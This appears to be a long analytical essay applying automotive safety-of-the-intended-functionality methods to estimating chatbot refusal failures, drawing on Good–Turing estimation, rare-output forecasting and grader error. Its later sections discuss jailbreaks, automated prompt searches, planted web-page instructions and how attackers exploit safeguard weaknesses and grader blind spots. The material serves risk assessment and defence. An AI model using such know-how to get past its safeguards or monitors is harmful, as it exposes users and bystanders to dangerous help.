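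The 85% figure does not show whether the classifier now misses more harmful requests. Suppose it used to flag 1,000 requests a day, 980 harmless and 20 harmful, and now flags 150. Those 150 could include all 20 harmful requests or only 2 of them. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The roughly 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 is even harder to interpret, because it reflects both greater precision and the looser policy on finding vulnerabilities.

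### Old evidence after an update

A fix can also reopen an earlier failure. For example, a developer who loosens a filter to help nurses may again let through the doses that a previous fix had blocked. ISO's remedy is regression testing, in which engineers retest each new release against every triggering event that produced hazardous behaviour. They also document complete testing for any release intended for production. They can test less if they justify it.

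Reusing earlier test results after a change is easier to justify for a car than for a language model. If engineers change only the limit on braking force, their tests of the radar's range are still valid. After further training of a language model, a developer cannot identify a part that the update left unchanged. If the developer changes only a classifier, tests of the model by itself remain valid, but tests of the whole system do not.

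Updates are also frequent. Between June and November 2026, Fable users had at least five different systems: the launch version, the version with the new cybersecurity classifier, the version with the narrower biology classifier, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic stress-tested the cybersecurity safeguards again, with help from outside testers, and found no evidence of a critical-severity way around them. Reusing the earlier result would have saved effort, but it would have assumed, without testing, that the safeguards still worked on the new model.

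*Efficient Black box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that when driving software changes regularly, testing it on a fixed set of scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence. The same can happen if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a known list of prompts. The old list still helps catch failures that return, but the developer also needs new conversations from each known class. It also helps to run the old and new versions of the model on the same 10,000 conversations and read every case in which a refusal became an answer, or the reverse. This is much less work than reading all 10,000, but it won't reveal failures that the two versions share.

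### Ten causes or ten thousand

Even if every fix works perfectly and breaks nothing, the total risk may hardly fall, because a great many causes of failure, each very rare, can together produce a large share of the risk. Koopman calls this the heavy-tail problem.

Two hypothetical chatbots each give harmful help 10 times in every million conversations. The first has 10 causes of failure and the second has 10,000. All causes within a chatbot are equally common, and the developer removes each one completely after seeing it once.

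| | Ten common causes | Ten thousand rare causes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each cause | 1 in a million conversations | 1 in a billion conversations |
| Failures per million conversations at the start | 10 | 10 |
| After the developer fixes ten causes | 0 | 9.99 |
| Conversations needed to find half the causes | About 690,000 | About 690 million |

The same ten repairs eliminate the first chatbot's failures and reduce the second's by a tenth of a percent. The developers can't tell from the initial failure rate which situation they are in. They can learn something from whether failures repeat. After five million conversations without any fixes, each chatbot will have failed about 50 times. The first will have failed about five times from each cause, while the second's 50 failures will probably all have different causes. (Statistical methods can use such counts to estimate how much risk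 remains unseen.)

Koopman (2018) made this argument about self-driving cars with larger numbers. In the example, two designs each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, but the first faces 100 kinds of surprise and the second faces 100,000. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen every kind in the first design about ten times. They have seen only 1% of the kinds in the second, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

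*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) directs the objection at the SOTIF process itself. If triggering events have a heavy tail, finding enough of them may cost too much, even when engineers have fixed every hazard they know about. Simulation may not help, because engineers often build simulations from recorded driving. An event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from 100 million miles of recordings, and replaying those recordings will not add it. Synthetic test conversations have the same limitation if a developer generates them by varying old transcripts.

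The developer needs far fewer conversations if fixes generalise. Suppose the ten thousand rare causes form 100 classes of 100, and each fix removes a whole class. The developer would then need about 7 million conversations to remove half the risk, instead of 690 million. Nobody has established how heavy the tail is for refusals, but users can write almost anything, so it would be rash to assume that there are only ten causes.

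A popular chatbot would encounter these causes faster than a fleet of cars, because at a billion conversations a week it would meet more than 6,000 of the ten thousand in its first week. The developer would still have to recognise the failures among all those conversations, and in each one a real user would already have received harmful help.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

One reply to the heavy-tail objection is that a system does not need a separate fix for every rare situation if it can recognize unfamiliar ones and respond cautiously. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* argues that repeatedly driving a self-driving car and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe, so the car needs to detect surprises. A chatbot could measure how far a conversation differs from the examples in its safety training, then use a more cautious model or ask the user a question when the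 difference is large.

This is difficult, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations they have not learned to handle. Koopman also points out that an edge case may be an unusual combination of ordinary things. A car's training data will include stop signs, poles and pedestrians, but the car must also recognize that a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole may be directing traffic. Similarly, each of the carer's messages would look ordinary to a detector that examined them one at a time, so the detector would have to compare whole conversations.

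Having people review every unfamiliar conversation is seldom practical. If a service has 10 million conversations a day and the detector flags 1% of them, reviewers have 100,000 to read. At five minutes each, this would take about 1,040 people working eight-hour days. Most flagged conversations will therefore need an automatic response, with human review for the most serious.

The other reply, from Koopman and Wagner, is to stop expecting conclusive evidence before release. Developers should test as much as is practical, so that they can reasonably expect the system to be safe, and then reduce the remaining uncertainty through small pilot deployments and close monitoring. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject using the promise of later updates to excuse a low initial standard.

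A staged release is good at catching a bad update. If 1% of the service's 10 million daily conversations go to the new version, the usual rate of 10 failures per million would produce about one failure a day. An update that made failures ten times as common would produce about ten, which a developer could notice within a day if monitoring detected them. The same stage is nearly useless for finding rare causes, because a condition that occurs once in a billion conversations would take about 10,000 days to appear, on average.

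### Monitoring and correction after release

Koopman and Wagner want developers to investigate near misses as well as actual harm, as airlines do. For a chatbot, a near miss could be a harmful answer that the model wrote but the output filter stopped. If the filter stops 99% of such answers, the developer will see 99 near misses for every failure that reaches a user, and can find the model's weaknesses much sooner. This works only for failures that the filter recognises, so developers still need to review a random sample of conversations and take users' reports seriously.

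Privacy protections limit what a developer can observe. Under a system that Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, business customers store their data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. This is reasonable for a hospital or bank, but the developer may not learn of a failure unless automated checks detect it or the customer reports it. A developer that relies on field monitoring should therefore state what share of its traffic it can monitor and agree with customers on which incidents they will report.

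Developers also need to prioritise incident reports. After the Amazon episode, Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to submit ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and said it was creating a team to monitor key submission channels around the clock. It also began drafting a common severity scale with several other companies. The proposed scale scores a technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily someone could discover it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. The scale assumes that someone is trying to cause harm, so it does not suit the carer's case. For a natural condition, developers could replace effort and discoverability with exposure, and score severity by the likely injury.

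Correcting a triggering condition sooner reduces the harm it causes. If a condition causes 10 failures a day and the developer takes 19 days to train and release a new classifier, it will cause about 190 failures. A temporary block that stops it after one day would limit this to about 10, but would also refuse some harmless requests until the new classifier is ready.

Fable 5 users also waited nineteen days, from the US government's order of 12 June to the model's return on 1 July. Anthropic had withdrawn the model because the order barred foreign nationals and the company could not check nationality in real time. The withdrawal stopped the reported technique from doing further harm through Fable while Anthropic prepared the fix, but it also cut off every legitimate user. A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose between a narrow block, a broad block and withdrawal. If it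 has published the model's weights, it cannot impose any of these on copies people have already downloaded.

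## Estimating the risk that remains

Once engineers have fixed the unsafe scenarios they know about, they need to estimate how much risk is left, including the risk from scenarios nobody has found. In the automotive approach, they first calculate how rare failures must be, then how long the system must run without a failure to support the claim that failures are that rare.

### How often a car may brake for no reason

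In an annex to the 2019 specification, ISO takes the first step for an emergency brake that sometimes activates when nothing is in the way. It compares the rear-end collisions the brake could cause with those that already happen in ordinary traffic, reasoning that the public accepts a rate below the existing one.

Not every false activation ends in a crash. To find the share that does, engineers simulate two cars travelling in line at the same speed. The front car brakes at up to 0.9 g, and the program draws the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time at random from known distributions. Traffic statistics supply the number of cars, the average distance each covers in a year, and the number of rear-end collisions. The limit is then

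tolerable distance between false activations = (distance the fleet drives ÷ rear-end collisions) × probability that a false activation causes a collision

In an invented example, the fleet drives 3 × 10¹¹ kilometres a year and has 10⁵ rear-end collisions, or one every 3 million kilometres. If one false activation in ten causes a collision, the tolerable distance between false activations is 300,000 kilometres, because ten of them would then cause one collision on average every 3 million kilometres, which matches the existing rate.

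ISO repeats the calculation for each range of speeds and multiplies the result by an assurance coefficient, a safety margin against setting the distance too low. The margin matters because the basic formula allows false activations to cause as many rear-end collisions as already happen, which would double the total if the brake prevented none of the existing ones.

The same reasoning gives a limit for refusal failures:

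tolerable number of conversations between failures = (conversations ÷ injuries at the accepted rate) × probability that a failure causes an injury

For the carer who asked about her mother's medicines, the last factor is 1%, based on the invented figures used earlier. If people already accept one serious injury per 100 million conversations with existing advice services (another invented figure), the chatbot can fail at most once per million conversations to stay within that rate.

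The risk estimate for the chatbot has much weaker inputs than the one for the car. Engineers can measure drivers' reaction times and the gaps between cars, but nobody has a comparable distribution for what people do with a dangerous answer. If 10% of failures rather than 1% led to serious injury, the limit would tighten to one failure per ten million conversations.

### How long a test has to run

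The second step is to calculate how many conversations without a failure would support a limit of one failure per million. If failures occur independently and at a constant average rate λ per conversation (a Poisson process), the probability of seeing none in n conversations is e^(−λn). A chatbot that averages one failure per million conversations therefore has a 37% chance of completing a million without one, so a test of that length with no failures is weak evidence that the failure rate is below the limit.

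A longer test makes a lucky pass less likely. If α is the confidence that the developer wants, the test needs a length τ at which a system right at the limit would pass with probability 1 − α. Setting e^(−λτ) equal to 1 − α and solving for τ gives the stopping rule in the 2019 specification:

τ = −ln(1 − α) / λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the developer needs about 3.0 million failure-free conversations. For 99%, it is 4.6 million. (The specification's text says that such a test shows a rate "greater than or equal to" λ, but the rule supports the opposite claim, that the rate is at most λ.)

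The 95% means that a chatbot which fails more often than the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the chatbot is safe enough.

ISO notes that 63% confidence requires a test of length 1/λ, where λ is the tolerable rate of false activations. If the tolerable rate for the emergency brake is one per 300,000 kilometres, driving that distance without a false activation gives only 63% confidence, and 95% takes about 900,000 kilometres. Engineers can account for this difference in the assurance coefficient.

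A developer who decides in advance to allow one failure during the test needs about 4.7 million conversations in total for 95% confidence. ISO warns that after an early failure the additional testing may have to be longer than the original test, so starting again from zero may not be enough. Restarting also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. If a chatbot's failure rate is exactly at the limit and the developer's fix after each failure has no effect, each new attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 40%. A safety case should therefore include the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

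Taking exposure into account can shorten the test considerably, as ISO allows for driver assistance. If only one conversation in 1,000 concerns dangerous doses, and this kind of failure can't happen in the others, then one failure per million conversations is the same as one per 1,000 relevant conversations. About 3,000 failure-free conversations on the subject would be enough. But the developer has to know which conversations are relevant. The carer's looked routine until near the end, so a sample chosen by opening question could easily leave out conversations like hers. The estimate of exposure also has to be right. If one conversation in 100 is actually relevant, the same 3,000 failure-free conversations support a limit of ten failures per million instead of one.

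### One in a million at current usage

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). If each user had one conversation a week, a rate of one refusal failure per million conversations would mean 1,200 failures a week. With the 1% chance of injury from the carer's example, 12 of those would end in serious injury.

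The number of users is uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. The estimate requires a count of conversations rather than people, which a developer can take from its own records.

At this scale, the service would handle 3.0 million conversations in about 25 minutes. The developer could easily collect enough of them after release, but the people in those conversations would bear the risk in the meantime. A stricter limit cannot be demonstrated before release. To show with 95% confidence that the whole service has at most one refusal failure a week, the developer would need 3.6 billion failure-free conversations, or three weeks of all its traffic.

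Car makers have the same difficulty. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) attributes it to most driving data containing little information about rare events. An automated car as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles, on average, before a fatal crash.

### What single sightings reveal

The stopping rule uses only the number of failures. A developer who has sorted the failures into classes can also estimate the unseen risk from how often each class repeats.

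Good–Turing estimation, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this into a number. It estimates the unseen mass, the total probability of all the classes that the sample missed, by dividing the number of classes seen exactly once by the size of the sample. A developer who reviews 200,000 conversations and finds 12 failure classes that each occur once would estimate

12 / 200,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁵

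or about 60 failures per million conversations from classes not yet seen. All the safe conversations count as one very common class, so they add nothing to the 12.

This works because we can treat a conversation drawn at random from the sample as if it were the next to arrive. It would be a failure of a kind absent from the other 199,999 only if it were one of the 12, and the chance of that is 12 in 200,000.

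*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives a formula for the estimator's mean squared error. When failures are rare, it implies a typical error of about √(Φ₁ + 2Φ₂)/n, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the numbers of classes seen once and twice. If another 4 classes occurred twice, the error is √20/200,000, or about 22 per million, on an estimate of roughly 60 per million. Even if the developer repaired every known class perfectly, the chatbot would probably still fail far more often than once per million.

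The method can also distinguish between the two hypothetical chatbots described in the discussion of rare causes. Both failed ten times per million conversations, but one had ten causes of failure and the other had ten thousand. After five million conversations, Good–Turing estimation would typically put the rate of failures from causes not yet seen at about 0.07 per million for the first chatbot and almost 10 per million for the second.

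The estimate depends on how the developer defines a class. If analysts split a class that occurred five times into five narrower ones, the number of classes seen only once rises from 12 to 17 and the estimate from 60 to 85 per million. Merging classes lowers the estimate, so a developer in a hurry to release might favor it. Analysts should set the rules for sorting failures before they see the results.

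A developer can also track the same quantity over time. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a podcast script about self-driving cars, recommends tracking how often testers meet a surprise, which is something missing from the requirements or the description of the operating domain. The idea comes from software engineering, where people have for more than 40 years used the rate at which testers find bugs to estimate how many remain. Ordinary mistakes in building the system don't count as surprises, so someone has to analyse each incident before counting it. If testers meet a surprise every hour, there is no reason to expect fewer just after release.

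For refusals, the measure could be the number of new failure classes found per 100,000 reviewed conversations. A fall from 30 to 14 to 6 over three months would be encouraging if the reviewers looked equally hard each month. A rise could mean that an update weakened the model or that users have started doing something new with it. According to the podcast script, the rate will probably never reach zero, and testers have to be looking for surprises to see them.

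### Situations with too few tests

Good–Turing estimation of refusal failures can only be used if the tests have found some failures. Another approach is to measure how much of the system's real use the tests have barely covered, which can be done even if nothing failed. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) do this by dividing use into distinct situations, choosing a minimum number of examples for each, and adding up the probabilities of the situations that fall short. With a minimum of one, the blind-spot mass equals the unseen mass.

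The measure separates two parts of a system's overall performance:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered situations + B × accuracy in the rest

where B is the blind-spot mass. Suppose a model handles risky requests correctly 99.9% of the time in well-covered situations and 95% of the time elsewhere, and that B is 20%. Its overall accuracy is then 98.92%. The thinly tested fifth of its use produces 1.00 of the 1.08 percentage points of error, so that is where more test conversations would help most.

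Pal and colleagues tried the measure on data from wearable motion sensors and on hospital records. In one public set of sensor data, they first defined a situation by activity alone, such as walking, which gave 14 situations for 1,533 short recordings. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number of situations to 78 and cut the average number of recordings in each from about 110 to about 20. They sorted 275 hospital admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With a minimum of five examples, the blind-spot mass was about 95% both for these admissions and for a finely divided set of sensor recordings.

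They take the match as evidence that machine learning systems in general have large blind spots, which seems too strong a conclusion. With only 275 admissions and a great many possible diagnoses, most codes were bound to appear fewer than five times, and the sensor figure comes from an especially fine division. Coarser divisions would have lowered both figures. The calculation also used each situation's share of the sample as its probability instead of a Good–Turing estimate. It therefore assigned zero probability to every situation the sample missed, and the probability of those situations matters most for a safety case.

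None of the experiments involved language models, but the measure is a useful check on a test plan. The table of languages, formats, users, conversation lengths and tools described earlier had 3,600 combinations. If a developer spread 10,000 test conversations evenly across them, each combination would get two or three. With a minimum of five conversations per combination, the blind-spot mass would be 100%.

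### Forecasting from near misses

A model can refuse every harmful request in a test and still answer one of them on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These percentages don't describe commercial chatbots, which have extra safeguards around the model, but one refusal is poor evidence of how a model will respond to the next thousand repeats of the same request.

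Each request therefore has a probability of producing harmful help, even if the model refused it in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures in a much larger set of requests. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, suggests that the share of requests above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

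In practice, this means every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the riskiest request by the same factor. The table continues an invented case in which that factor is two thirds.

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
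| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure, but one of the next 100,000 users might well send a request that often causes a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk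 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

Most of these results measure the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers and searched them for key information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the experiment covered a single model and 10,000 requests.

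Repeated sampling requires many answers when harmful ones are rare, and Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from this version, and weight each answer according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if half of 500 answers are harmful and each was 5,000 times more likely under the altered version, the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. In their tests, the technique matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester of a closed model would need the developer's help.

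They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the risk. Llama's probability of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the riskiest of 25 innocent rewordings. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when other people phrase the request differently. A forecast for unseen requests worked well in the same study, but the test was easy because the unseen set was only a little more than twice as large as the test set, and a random split will usually put rewordings of the same request in both.

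### When the rare cases are different in kind

Extending the line to rare requests works only if they continue the pattern of the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into parts. One part is random noise from the small sample, which usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. Another arises if the tail of the scores curves, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying part comes from a rare kind of input absent from the test but present in use, because it always makes the forecast too low.

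They tested the forecast on prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 60), even though the larger set had only eight times as many prompts as the test. An offensive first word is a much milder failure than dangerous instructions, but the result suggests that the earlier study's 34% figure is optimistic for natural prompts.

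Fitting a better line would not solve this if common inputs carry no information about the rare ones. Testing a thousand short questions in English might give excellent forecasts for a million such questions, but none for a forty-message conversation in the carer's language. The developer has to find conversations of that kind by other means and then test enough of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures become easier to forecast. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. The method needs a precaution, because without one, training improved the forecast but raised the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%. A model can fail predictably and still be unsafe, so a safety case that cites an accurate forecast should also give the predicted risk.

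### A grader that is wrong once in a hundred

All these methods depend on a grader, usually another language model, to decide which answers are failures. False alarms from the grader are already a problem in automated red teaming, and they matter even more at the low failure rates considered here. If the chatbot fails once per million conversations, a sample of 3 million contains about 3 real failures, but a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations will add about 30,000 false alarms.

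The reported failure rate would be about 1%, ten thousand times the true rate. It would barely change if the chatbot failed ten times as often, because that would add only 27 failures, while the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 170 either way.

The developer could try to measure the grader's error rate and subtract it. On 100,000 conversations known to be safe, the grader would flag about 1,000, but chance alone would leave an uncertainty of about 300 per million in the measured rate, which is 300 times the quantity the developer wants to estimate. Importance sampling doesn't help either, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers, including those it flags by mistake.

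People could read the flagged conversations instead. At five minutes each, 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, which is practical for a major release but not for every update. A second grader whose errors are unrelated to the first's would reduce the number to read to about 300. But two language models with similar training will probably make many of the same errors, so the reduction is likely to be smaller.

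A grader's misses are less visible than its false alarms. If it overlooks half of all failures at random, the developer needs 6.0 million conversations without a reported failure instead of 3.0 million. If it overlooks every failure of one kind, no amount of testing with that grader will reveal those failures. For example, a grader that recognises distress poorly in the carer's language would approve the chatbot's dangerous answer.

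### Conditions for a valid estimate

The test conversations must resemble real use. ISO handles this for the emergency brake with a plan for collecting data, whose example assigns 35% of the driving to night and 5% to fog. A chatbot needs similar shares for language, subject and length. Suppose a model fails 9 times per million in long conversations and 0.1 times per million in short ones. If long conversations make up 10% of real use but 1% of the test, the test will suggest about 0.2 failures per million, while the true rate is about 1. (An attacker changes the mix on purpose, which is a harder problem.)

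The conversations also have to be independent. A developer might produce 3.0 million of them by making 1,000 variations on each of 3,000 originals. If all the variations on an original succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to only 3,000 independent conversations and supports a limit of one failure per 1,000. The large effect of rewording that Angell and colleagues measured suggests that variations do not always succeed or fail together, so the effective number of independent conversations lies somewhere between 3,000 and 3.0 million. Narrowing that range requires measuring how often related conversations fail together.

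The system must not change during the test, because a failure rate averaged over several versions may not be accurate for any of them. In an annex on validation, ISO expects the average distance between unintended behaviours to drop whenever engineers add a function, then rise again as they fix the new problems.

Finally, the estimate depends on someone noticing the failures. The developer can check how many are missed by planting known failures among the test conversations. If graders and reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted failures, they are missing a quarter, and the developer needs 4.0 million conversations without a reported failure rather than 3.0 million. This correction is probably too small, because the developer can only plant kinds of failure that it already knows about.

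## Why deliberate attack breaks the argument

The estimates of remaining risk assume that people find a model's weaknesses by chance. Some users look for them on purpose, and ISO 21448 does not cover most of those users.

### Where the standard draws the line

The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the manufacturer did not intend but could have expected. According to ISO, it does not apply to cybersecurity threats or to feature abuse, which consists of "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use".

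Deliberately breaking a rule is not always feature abuse. ISO's 2019 specification lists guide words to help engineers identify possible misuse. One is "intentional", with violating traffic regulations as an example. Another example is a driver who leaves the seat while the car drives itself on a highway. The 2022 edition also includes foreseeable misuse by other people on the road.

The exclusion has widened over time. In 2019, ISO defined feature abuse as an intentional alteration to the system's operation. In a 2021 draft, ISO changed this to an intentional action that clearly violates the intended use. The 2022 edition also excludes use of the system "with the intention to cause harm" from misuse, a phrase that was not in the 2019 definition.

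Someone who tries to get past a refusal with a cleverly worded request doesn't alter the model, so the 2019 definition of feature abuse arguably leaves that person in scope. Under the 2022 wording, the same person is out of scope if the developer's terms of use clearly forbid the request. Read literally, the 2022 wording would let a developer exclude more requests from its safety analysis by forbidding them in its terms of use.

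ISO assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, which includes guidance on penetration testing. But ISO's table dividing these responsibilities has no entry for feature abuse. A harmful request to a chatbot looks more like feature abuse than hacking, because it usually comes from an account holder typing into the normal text box. A developer who borrowed both automotive standards could therefore find that neither clearly covers such requests.

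### The driver who fools the hands-on check

An example in the 2019 specification shows how the exclusion affects a safety argument. A lane-keeping system uses a camera to track the road markings and steers back when the car gets too close to the edge of its lane. Drivers may come to rely on it and take their hands off the wheel. If the camera then misreads the crossed markings before a construction zone, the car could steer into oncoming traffic before the driver can take over.

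The engineers add a sensor that detects hands on the wheel and a warning that triggers when there are none. They test the sensor, study how people respond to the warning, and look for unknown scenarios in a long endurance run. During that run, the sensor falsely detects hands only when someone has deliberately altered the wheel. ISO classes this as abuse, and the example ends with the residual risk judged acceptable.

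The engineers had found a way to defeat their safeguard, and they left it out of the estimate. This is defensible for a car, because the driver has to tamper with each wheel separately, gains little from it, and is likely to be among the people hurt. Other people on the road never agreed to the risk, though, so the case isn't completely clear. A jailbreak, by contrast, takes no effort to copy, gives its user what they wanted, and may injure somebody who has never used a chatbot.

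Suppose a model gives harmful help in 5 of every million ordinary conversations, and in 400 of 1,000 conversations in which testers try to get past its safeguards. If the developer excluded the second result as abuse, the safety case would include only the first. That estimate would still cover a carer who asks about her mother's medicines and a nurse who needs an overdose threshold. But developers train models to refuse requests for weapons largely because a few people will ask with bad intentions, and the estimate would leave those people out.

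### Five cases near the line

For refusals, distinguishing between natural and adversarial conditions is more useful. A condition is natural if it arises without anyone looking for the system's weakness, and adversarial if someone selects or constructs it because it makes the system fail.

| Case | Who picked the condition because it works? | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| A user rewords a question after a refusal | Nobody at first, but the user does if this continues until something works | Natural at first, then adversarial |
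| A novelist asks for a realistic poisoning scene | Nobody | Natural |
| A teenager pastes in a jailbreak from a forum | Whoever wrote the jailbreak | Adversarial |
| An attacker runs a program that searches for a working prompt | The attacker | Adversarial |
| An assistant reads a web page containing instructions that a stranger planted for it | The stranger | Adversarial |

Rewording a refused request is normal behaviour. A nurse who adds that she works in intensive care is correcting the model's mistake, and a person in crisis may also ask twice. Developers can measure how often people do this and include it in the natural risk, but they need to count people rather than messages. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 4.9% for someone who asks five times and about 39% for someone who asks fifty times. By the fiftieth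 version, the user is choosing words based on how the model responded to earlier ones, which makes the triggering condition adversarial whatever the motive.

A poisoner could send exactly the same text as the novelist, so an analyst can't always separate innocent from deliberate uses of a condition by reading transcripts. The same condition can have a natural frequency, which depends on how many people write crime fiction, and a second frequency, which depends on how many people have learned that it works.

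In the last case, the user does nothing wrong. The 2019 ISO specification includes a similar case. In some places, people paint an optical illusion of a child running into the road so that drivers slow down. The picture can also cause a car's camera system to detect a child, and ISO treats this as a limitation to design around, for example by checking the camera against radar. If someone painted the same picture to make automated cars brake, it would presumably count as an attack and fall under the security standard, even though the camera would receive the same image and the same radar check would help.

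It therefore makes sense to record the insufficiency in each of these cases and try to repair it. The motive matters later, when the developer estimates how often the condition will occur.

### Chance and choice

The risk from natural conditions is a sum over all of them:

natural risk = Σ p(c) × h(c)

Here p(c) is the exposure to condition c, meaning the share of conversations in which c occurs, and h(c) is the chance that the model gives harmful help when c occurs. A dangerous condition adds little to the sum if it is rare enough.

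An attacker does not face a random mixture of conditions. With a budget B of time, skill and money, the attacker can reach some set of conditions C(B) and will choose the best of them:

attacker's chance per attempt = max h(c), for c in C(B)

Exposure has dropped out of the formula. The table applies both formulas to a chatbot with four invented conditions.

| Condition | Exposure p(c) | Chance of harmful help h(c) | Contribution to natural risk |
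|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short conversation | 89.9% | 1 in 10 million | 0.09 per million |
| Long conversation | 10% | 1 in a million | 0.10 per million |
| Unusual format | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 per million |
| One peculiar combination of features | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 | 0.0005 per million |

Without deliberate attack, the expected rate is about 0.29 failures per million conversations, well below the limit of one per million. But an attacker who can find the unusual combination of triggering conditions succeeds half the time.

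The two formulas also lead to different priorities for repairs. Fixing the failures in long conversations lowers the natural risk by about a third but leaves the attacker's best chance at 50%. Fixing the peculiar combination instead lowers the natural risk by less than 0.2%, so a team that set its priorities by natural risk would leave that repair until last, even though it reduces the attacker's best chance to 1 in 10,000.

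The residual-risk argument depends on five premises: exposure is fixed, it is independent of where the system is weak, conditions unseen in testing are rare in use, fixes lower the future failure rate, and the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Attackers weaken every premise except the last, which can fail without any attacker.

### Fixed exposure

A car maker can plan its test driving around how often fog occurs, because next year's weather will be much like this year's. An attacker decides how often to try. If each attempt has an independent chance h of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

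1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

For h = 10⁻⁴, this gives 1% after 100 attempts, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. The result is the same whether one person makes 10,000 attempts or 10,000 people make one each.

Testing against such an attacker takes far more attempts than attacking. By the stopping rule described earlier, about 30,000 attempts without a failure give 95% confidence that h is no higher than 10⁻⁴. But if h is exactly 10⁻⁴, an attacker who also makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of success. To hold that attacker to a 5% chance, the developer needs h to be no more than about 1.7 per million. Showing this with the same confidence takes about 1.75 million failure-free attempts, about 58 times as many as the attacker makes.

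These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true. Repeating a request that the model reliably refuses will keep failing, but someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 10,000 attempts.

### Exposure that follows the weakness

Fog is equally common whether a car's camera handles it well or badly. In the natural sum, p(c) is a fact about the world and h(c) is a fact about the system, so engineers can measure them separately and multiply.

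People who want harmful help keep whatever works and drop the rest, which takes no skill and shifts exposure towards the conditions in which the model is weakest. If everyone who gets harmful help from the chatbot in the table tries again under the same condition, they succeed on average about 9 times in 10,000, roughly 3,000 times the overall rate. Those who succeed twice succeed on a third try about 48% of the time, because 96% of them have by chance used the peculiar combination.

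Such people are very rare at first. Only about one in four billion conversations would lead to a second success, so at a billion conversations a week, the first such conversation would come after about a month. One such person is enough if they then show the text to others.

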